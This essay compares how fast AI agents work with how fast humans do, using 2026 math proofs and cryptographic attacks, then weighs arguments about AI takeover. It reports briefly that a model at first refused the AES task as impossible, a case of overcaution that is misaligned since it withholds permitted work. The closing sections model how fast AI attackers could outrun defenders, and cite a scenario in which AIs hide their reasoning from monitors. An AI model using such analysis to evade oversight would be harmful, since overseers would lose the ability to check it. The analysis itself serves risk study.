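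People spent few of the fifty years on this approach, so the ratio of fifty years to one hour, about 440,000, overstates the AI's speed advantage. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician quoted by The Decoder, traces the main ideas to a 1983 paper and thinks someone could have found the proof in the 1980s. He suspects people tried the obvious labelling, saw it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. Experts and students may also spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, according to Andrew Sutherland of MIT in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). An expert who had persisted with this approach might have needed only weeks, but there is no record of such an attempt.

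### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

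OpenAI started working on the Millennium Prize Problems on September 1, 2026, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of them. It assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents ran on an internal model that was still in training and was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

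One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a newer version of the model during the run and used Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version for the proof checker Lean, bringing the total to about 105 hours.

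The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million each. OpenAI does not give the model's generation speed, but the totals limit it. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. In fact many of them joined later. If the Euler agents started with the first launch, their solution came with about 38 hours left, which gives a lower estimate for the main effort:

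| Assumption | Agent-hours | Time for one copy working alone | Tokens a second per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents for all 88 hours | 880,000 | 100 years | 41 |
| 10,000 agents for the last 38 hours only | 380,000 | 43 years | 95 |

At 41 tokens a second, the agents would have been writing almost nonstop at close to GPT-6 Astra's standard speed. To reach 95, the model must have run at about twice its standard speed. The true number of agent-hours is probably between the values in the two rows.

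Neither row shows how long a single agent would need. An agent working alone would not repeat other agents' attempts, but no other agent could take over if it got stuck. OpenAI published no run with fewer agents, so the time saved by using 10,000 is unknown. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or one every 20 minutes over the 88 hours. By that measure, they worked mostly on their own.

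OpenAI executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, which Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, prices at $15 million. More than half of those tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports a solution to only one of these, Euler. A speed ratio for Navier–Stokes alone leaves out the runs on other problems, just as the office-task ratios left out tasks the agents didn't complete.

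### The human work behind the proof

Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but the agents started from more recent work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years on an unusual method that adds up infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the sum breaks down. By 2023 they had used it to produce a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was too irregular for the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the remaining step was to make the force smooth, and that OpenAI relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work.

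Their method also pointed to the outside force as the part of the problem where progress was possible. According to Scientific American, most experts had left this force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a breakdown could occur. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed the Navier–Stokes equations could break down.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, started using the same method about a year before OpenAI's run. They used Claude and Codex extensively and made slow progress until August 15, 2026, when they found a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Their time is the closest figure to a human time for this research, but the comparison is poor because they had AI help, OpenAI's Euler result was a different theorem (without any outside force), and they did not finish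 Navier–Stokes. If the year had been full-time work for one person, about 2,000 hours, OpenAI's 50 hours on Euler would give a speed ratio of 40.

The rumours also gave OpenAI an advantage that Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to set off a search costing millions of dollars. Someone who knows that a solution exists can keep going through failures that would make others stop. The instruction in the cycle double cover prompt to assume that a proof exists has much the same effect.

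### Attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to stay secure against quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of 67 million.

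Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, gave occasional guidance over a week. If the 60 hours were spread over that week, the work took up to 168 hours of wall-clock time. Several agents worked at once. One dismissed the central idea as unworkable, another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

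Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but reviewers did not spend those two years looking for this attack. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but left open whether anyone could find one. Mythos found it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. An expert looking for the symmetry might have found it quickly, though no expert found it in those two years.

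Another result in the same post took much longer to check than to find. AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer. Mythos found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far too slow to use. The model at first refused to try, responding that nobody could improve on the known attacks. After a few short messages of encouragement, it found the attack in about a week, using about a billion output tokens. That averages about 1,650 tokens a second, equivalent to 33 copies writing constantly at 50 tokens a second each.

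Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. Learning the field, checking the attack and writing it up took several hundred hours. With this work included, it took about five weeks instead of one to get from the start of the search to a trusted result. The researchers were not cryptographers, so specialists could have checked it sooner. The HAWK attack didn't require a month of checking, because it can be run, and a successful run recovers the key. When checking time is counted, the speed advantage is therefore much larger on problems whose answers a computer can test.

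### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean offers a similar test for mathematics. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, and the final proof was 129 pages long. Translating such a proof into Lean, known as formalisation, is slow because the translator must write out every step, including those that mathematicians skip.

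Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026, with people only occasionally giving instructions about priorities. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and generated about six billion output tokens. At 50 tokens a second without a break, generating that many tokens would take one copy 3.8 years, or 126 copies 11 days. The speed therefore came partly from the number of copies and perhaps partly from faster generation.

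The 11 days cover only the successful run. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. Agents use the map to choose their next task, so many can work at once without repeating one another's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final code, excluding automatically generated text.

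The agents misjudged their own speed, as did the agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan gave "1–3 weeks" for the rest of one major theorem. That afternoon they cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. One agent also underestimated a lemma, rating it at a few days before a second agent noticed that it depended on a theorem that the project had rated at months.

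The classification of finite simple groups is a much longer proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite ones that do not break down into smaller ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People took a larger part here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and describes a blueprint that Axiom gave the agents at the start. The agents also did more than translate the published proof, since Axiom had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published record and use a different argument for one theorem.

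No person could have kept up with this pace alone. Reading 15,000 pages at two minutes a page, the speed for ordinary prose, takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and everyone reads research mathematics more slowly than that.

Such projects can be done without a laboratory's budget. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which concerns writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes.

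### Which human time to compare with

The most obvious human figure for each result gives an enormous speed ratio in calendar time:

| Result | AI wall-clock time | Human figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover | just under 1 hour | open for about 50 years | 440,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | open since 1934 | 9,200 |
| HAWK attack | 60 hours | two years of expert review | 290 |
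| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | five-year research grant | 170 |

The shortest and most elementary proof, which took at most 64 agent-hours, has the largest ratio. The ratio for Navier–Stokes is about a fiftieth as large, although that proof took thousands of times as much work. The number of years a problem was open therefore reflects how long it went without the right attempt, and is a poor measure of how fast the AI worked.

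If experts spent 1,000 hours looking for a solution without finding it, a success would have taken them more than 1,000 hours. So failed attempts give a minimum for the human time, but nobody knows how many hours people spent on these problems. The minimum also applies only to problems on which people failed. Bloom points out that AI companies attack many open problems and report the ones they solve, and expects problems like the cycle double cover conjecture to be a small proportion of those still open. The published results are therefore bound to make the AI look faster than it would on a random sample of research problems.

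The planned length of a human formalisation project is a better comparison, since people and AI start from the same published proof and a computer checks both results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began the human Fermat project in 2024 and holds a five-year grant for it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Five years of full-time work by one person is about 10,000 hours, so 264 hours of AI time gives a ratio of 38 in working time instead of 170. Several people contribute to the human project, which would raise the number of hours, but the grant need not mean five years of full-time work on this one proof.

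The two projects were also producing somewhat different things. Most of Claude's code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, would accept. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write, according to one of its maintainers, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. The Fermat agents wrote more than five times as many lines in 11 days, but a library maintained for reuse needs far fewer lines for the same mathematics, so line counts exaggerate the difference. Buzzard, whose project the AI overtook, nevertheless considers AI-written proofs of this kind robust enough for others to build on.

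There was no comparable schedule for people to formalise the classification of finite simple groups. In a Lean community forum thread that included Buzzard (2024), another participant guessed that this might take more work than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and bet that an AI would do it before people did. The nearest completed human project formalised one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, whose proof is about 255 pages long. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished it in 2012 after six years, though part of that time went into building a library that later projects could use.

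The working time of one expert would be the fairest baseline for most purposes, and the earlier comparisons on everyday professional tasks used it. It requires a problem that an expert has solved. The First Proof problem set comes close, with ten research-level problems that their authors had recently solved. At least a couple had been open for years before that. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Such problems would give a real speed ratio for research only if experts logged their hours while solving them and the solutions stayed private until the models had tried them.

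Earlier human work affects the baseline differently in each case. Both formalisation projects started from a finished proof, as any human team would, so the proof gives neither side an advantage. Claude's version also reuses 106 files adapted from earlier human formalisations, but a new human team could have used them too. With Navier–Stokes, HAWK and the cycle double cover, people had already built most of the tools and the AI took the last step, so the human time for that step starts when the tools were ready. For Navier–Stokes that was around 2023, when Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their Euler result, about three years before OpenAI's proof. Dividing three years by 88 hours gives a calendar ratio of 300 instead of 9,200, and even that counts years in which only a few people were working on the method.

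The baseline also depends on who would otherwise do the work. The operator of the HAWK run would first have had to learn lattice cryptography, and the people who checked the AES attack spent much of their several hundred hours learning the subject. The AI has a much larger advantage over such people than over specialists, just as it would have a larger advantage over METR's contractors than over METR's maintainers.

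## What slower or faster agents change in arguments about AI takeover

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems seize control from people, who cannot win it back. Several writers argue that speed makes this more likely. Slower agents weaken that argument. How much they weaken it depends on how many copies can run, what else the work has to wait for, and how fast defenders are.

### The argument from speed

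The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI systems finish strategic work, such as planning, hacking, research and persuasion, much faster than people.
2. The available computers can run many copies at once.
3. The people and institutions that would have to stop them react at human speed.
4. AI systems that tried to take control could therefore act before anyone responded.

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million AI "geniuses" as a new country, and to judge it as a national security adviser would. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though he rejects the view that theory alone makes such a choice inevitable or even probable. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses slow-motion video to convey the difference in speed between AI and people. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*,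 a blog post by a contributor to that scenario, concludes that if progress goes as fast as the scenario supposes, there will be no time for a public campaign or legislation, and safety will depend on a few people inside the AI companies.

In their 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path from a superhuman coder to a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task into three stages. They estimate that people working without AI would need about 4, 19 and 95 years to complete the successive stages. With AI doing more and more of the research, their median estimate for all three together is about one year, with wide error margins.

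### The objection from long reasoning

The title of the LessWrong post *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* sums up the optimistic objection. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for the reasoning chain.) If models solve harder problems by writing longer chains, their speed advantage over humans shrinks on the hard problems where a takeover would need it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) supports this mechanism. Reinforcement learning lets models solve new tasks largely because they can make good use of longer outputs, and harder tasks often need more steps.

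A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that models' speed advantage is too large for this to matter. Larger models write about 100 tokens a second around the clock, while a person thinks at perhaps one token a second for eight hours a day, making the person 300 times slower. The participant added that someone who can't solve a problem in 20 years will seldom solve it in 40, so a model that can solve a hard problem at all will probably solve it fast.

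The figure of 300 depends on the guess of one token a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another companion paper to AI 2027, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that people think at ten words a second. Against a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the three assumptions give very different leads:

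| Estimate | Human thinking, tokens a second | Model's lead while both work | Model's lead if it works 24 hours a day and the person 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong participant | 1 | 50 | 150 |
| Epoch AI | 8.4 | 6 | 18 |
| Dean | 13 | 3.8 | 11 |

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about six times as fast as a person thinks, using Epoch AI's estimate that people get through about 30,000 tokens of thought an hour. A long chain of thought can use up that lead. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes people an hour. Writing that many tokens would take the model between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which suggests that runs near a million tokens are uncommon or that the models wrote faster than 50 tokens a second.

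The objection is therefore right that models take longer on hard work, but the time they take can still be short by human standards. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 13 million tokens each, which would take one copy three days at 50 tokens a second.

### Which strategic work resembles the timed tasks

Writing attack software and sorting through stolen files resemble common programming and data tasks. When agents succeed at those tasks, they are often six to ten times as fast as people. Searching for an unknown weakness resembles the HAWK attack, which took Anthropic's model about 60 hours. A computer can test the result in all these cases, so an agent quickly learns whether it has succeeded.

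Much of strategy has no such test, because a plan to win over officials or mislead an intelligence service may take months to fail. Agents do badly when they have to judge their own work, as they did on the follow-up research problems that laboratory scientists set. A takeover attempt also allows fewer retries than an office task, because a failed intrusion may alert the defenders.

Other parts of the work resemble tasks on which agents have been slow. Agents using live websites took longer than people even when they succeeded, and an attacker who has to operate unfamiliar software through its screen faces the same obstacles. In games that did not pause for agents, people acted several times as often as the agents did.

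Nobody has timed people and AI systems on negotiation, deception or military planning against a live opponent. Hacking is easier to measure, but there is no good comparison for it either. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites an incident disclosed by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved many thousands of automated actions, but notes that no comparable human baseline exists. The claim that AI does strategic work many times faster than people is an extrapolation from tasks that are shorter and easier to check.

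### Copies against speed

The same computers can run many slow copies or a few fast ones:

**copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second for each copy**

**tasks finished per hour = total tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ tokens per task**

A supply of 10 million tokens a second runs 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, or at most 10,000 at 1,000. The speed of each copy does not appear in the second formula, so at a fixed supply it has no effect on total output:

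| Tokens per task | Tokens a second per copy | Copies | Time per task | Tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 200,000 | 33 minutes | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 minutes | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 50 | 200,000 | 5.6 hours | 36,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 36,000 |

When a task needs a chain of thought with ten times as many tokens, each copy of the AI takes ten times as long, and all the copies together finish a tenth as many tasks. This makes the optimistic objection stronger than it first looks, because an AI that needs very long chains is short of labour as well as slow.

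Slow copies can still do a lot of work in total. If each task in the table takes a person an hour, each copy in the third row works at less than a fifth of human speed, but together the copies do as much as 36,000 people working at the same time. Since they don't stop at night or at weekends, they do as much in a week as about 150,000 full-time staff.

The table overstates the advantage of fast copies, because running each copy faster reduces the total number of tokens the chips produce per second. 28 of the racks that Epoch AI modelled could give 280,000 copies 36 tokens a second each, or about 10 million in total. At 105 tokens a second each, the same racks could run only 28,000 copies, and the total would fall by 70%. An attacker with a fixed number of chips would therefore have to give up nine tenths of its copies to make the rest about three times as fast.

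The speed of each copy decides the outcome when there is a deadline and the work can't be divided. If defenders will close a security hole in 24 hours and the attack requires writing 10 million tokens in sequence, a copy running at 50 tokens a second needs 56 hours and fails. At 1,000 tokens a second, it needs under three hours. Adding 199,999 more slow copies would help only if they could take over parts of the work, and many tasks can be divided only to a limited extent.

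The number of copies that could run in practice is very uncertain. According to *Counting AGIs*, little would change at first if human-level AI were expensive to run, while a hundred million copies would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million human-equivalent workers on tasks that its models can do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, assuming each worker uses about 58 million output tokens a month. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough leading agents to match the weekly hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

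These totals cover everyone's chips. Companies and their customers, including defenders, would direct most of the agents. An AI that acted against its operators would have only the copies it could divert or run on stolen computing capacity. Li and Bye also count hours without accounting for quality or speed.

### Delays that faster thinking does not remove

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate shows how little speed can matter once something else sets the pace. Their hundredfold speedup in coding makes research only about five times as fast, and by Amdahl's law slower agents would lose surprisingly little of that gain:

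| Speedup in coding | Speedup in research |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 5.0 |
| 30 times | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 2.2 |

An agent ten times slower than the one Kokotajlo and Lifland assume would still give almost three quarters of the gain. Anyone who doubts their forecast because agents are slow has to argue that agents work at close to human speed, or that experiments take a larger share of the time than Kokotajlo and Lifland think.

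Experiments also compete with the agents for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company should run no AI agents as researchers if their ideas are no better than those of its best people, because experiments limit research output. Dean similarly expects a leading company in late 2027 to spend 35% of its computing on experiments and 6% on running a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Astral Codex Ten answers that faster researchers must make some difference even when computing stays fixed, and that AI researchers in a survey mostly expected AI help to speed up their work somewhat.

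Delays are longer outside the data centre. A commenter on Critch's post objected that even a superintelligent AI may have to act through physical processes that take human-scale time, and asked for specific attacks that only a faster thinker could carry out. Factories are the clearest example of such delays. In the Second World War the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run. With almost unlimited money and official support, it was producing a bomber an hour three years later. AI 2027 supposes that superintelligence could manage a comparable conversion in one year, which the Astral Codex Ten post itself describes as hard to believe. Robots are scarce too. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts production of four-legged robots, a more established type than humanoids, at about 81,000.

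Amodei replies that an AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot of work for clients they have never met. But an AI that hires people has to wait for them to answer, agree and turn up. Hackers who send deceptive messages also have to wait for a victim to open one.

Human organisations are also slow, which can favour the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that changes to strategic defence systems generally take very long, so a country might be unable to keep up with an adversary that used AI to speed up its science. It also expects that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate. An agent that spends a week on a plan is slower than forecast, but a legislature might need a year to respond, so even an agent working at human speed could be ahead.

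### How quickly defenders react

Defenders can sometimes react faster than human speed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that people can prepare settings for heightened alert in advance, and some of these changes would take effect as fast under human command as under AI command. Wiping a machine or shutting down a service is riskier to automate, since an attacker might trick the defending AI into doing the damage itself. AI also speeds up human defenders' work. Hugging Face reported that AI-assisted analysis cut the time to reconstruct its incident from days to hours.

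*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) expresses the race between the two sides as a product, λτ. Above 1, defenders typically detect an attacker sooner than the attacker can get past a defence. A simplified version shows how much speed could matter. Let τ be the attacker's average time per defence and λ the rate at which defenders detect the attack, with constant odds from moment to moment. The attacker then gets past *n* defences undetected with probability

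**1 / (1 + λτ)^*n***

| Attacker | λτ | Chance of passing ten defences |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten times faster at everything | 0.1 | 39% |
| Ten times faster, but 70% of the original time was waiting | 0.73 | 1 in 240 |

The attacker in the second row is nearly 400 times as likely to succeed as the one in the first, and defenders would need about 73 defences instead of ten to restore the original odds. Speed can therefore matter far more in an attack than in office work, because the outcome depends on who acts first. The third row is closer to many real attacks, in which some steps can't be sped up by a faster attacker. The network connection limits how quickly files can be copied out, and encrypting a hard drive takes as long for an AI as for a human.

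Defenders can also lengthen τ by requiring human approval for risky actions, slowing down transfers or locking accounts. Many attackers already move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they would gain little from thinking faster. If AI also made detection ten times as fast, λτ would return to 1 in the second row. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effect of automation on security depends on both sides' abilities and on how the systems are built.

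There is little sign so far that faster attackers have overwhelmed ordinary defences. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, US adults were no more likely to report cyber incidents in September 2026 than in June, around the launch of Claude Fable 5. The polls covered ordinary users over a few months, so they are weak evidence about attacks on governments or power grids, and no evidence about an AI that acts for itself.

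### Whether the gap will widen

Models are learning to do the same work in fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a test of hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. If generation speed and the way work is split between chains stayed the same, the answers would arrive nearly nine times sooner. Chips and software are also improving. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

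The gap may not widen, because tasks are getting harder and chips are scarce. Developers use much of each improvement to attempt longer tasks, which take longer chains of reasoning. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, though it called its measures of demand imperfect. Even if capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly double each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Providers short of chips have reason to serve more users from each one, which makes every copy of a model slower. AI companies also add to the shortage through their own use. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use, for example, has recently doubled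 roughly every month.

AI is pulling further ahead of people on any fixed task, even though the hardest tasks a model can only just complete may continue to take hours or days. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. At the fastest price declines Epoch has observed, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. If a dangerous ability first appears in a slow and expensive form, defenders would have some warning before it becomes fast and cheap, provided that developers look for it and tell others what they find.

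Companies also have a reason to shorten that interval at the expense of safety. In the version of AI 2027 that ends badly, AI systems stop reasoning in English and pass internal numerical signals to one another, which is faster and conveys more. Researchers can then no longer check the reasoning or the messages for signs that the systems are plotting. In the version that people survive, the companies keep the slower written reasoning and monitor it.
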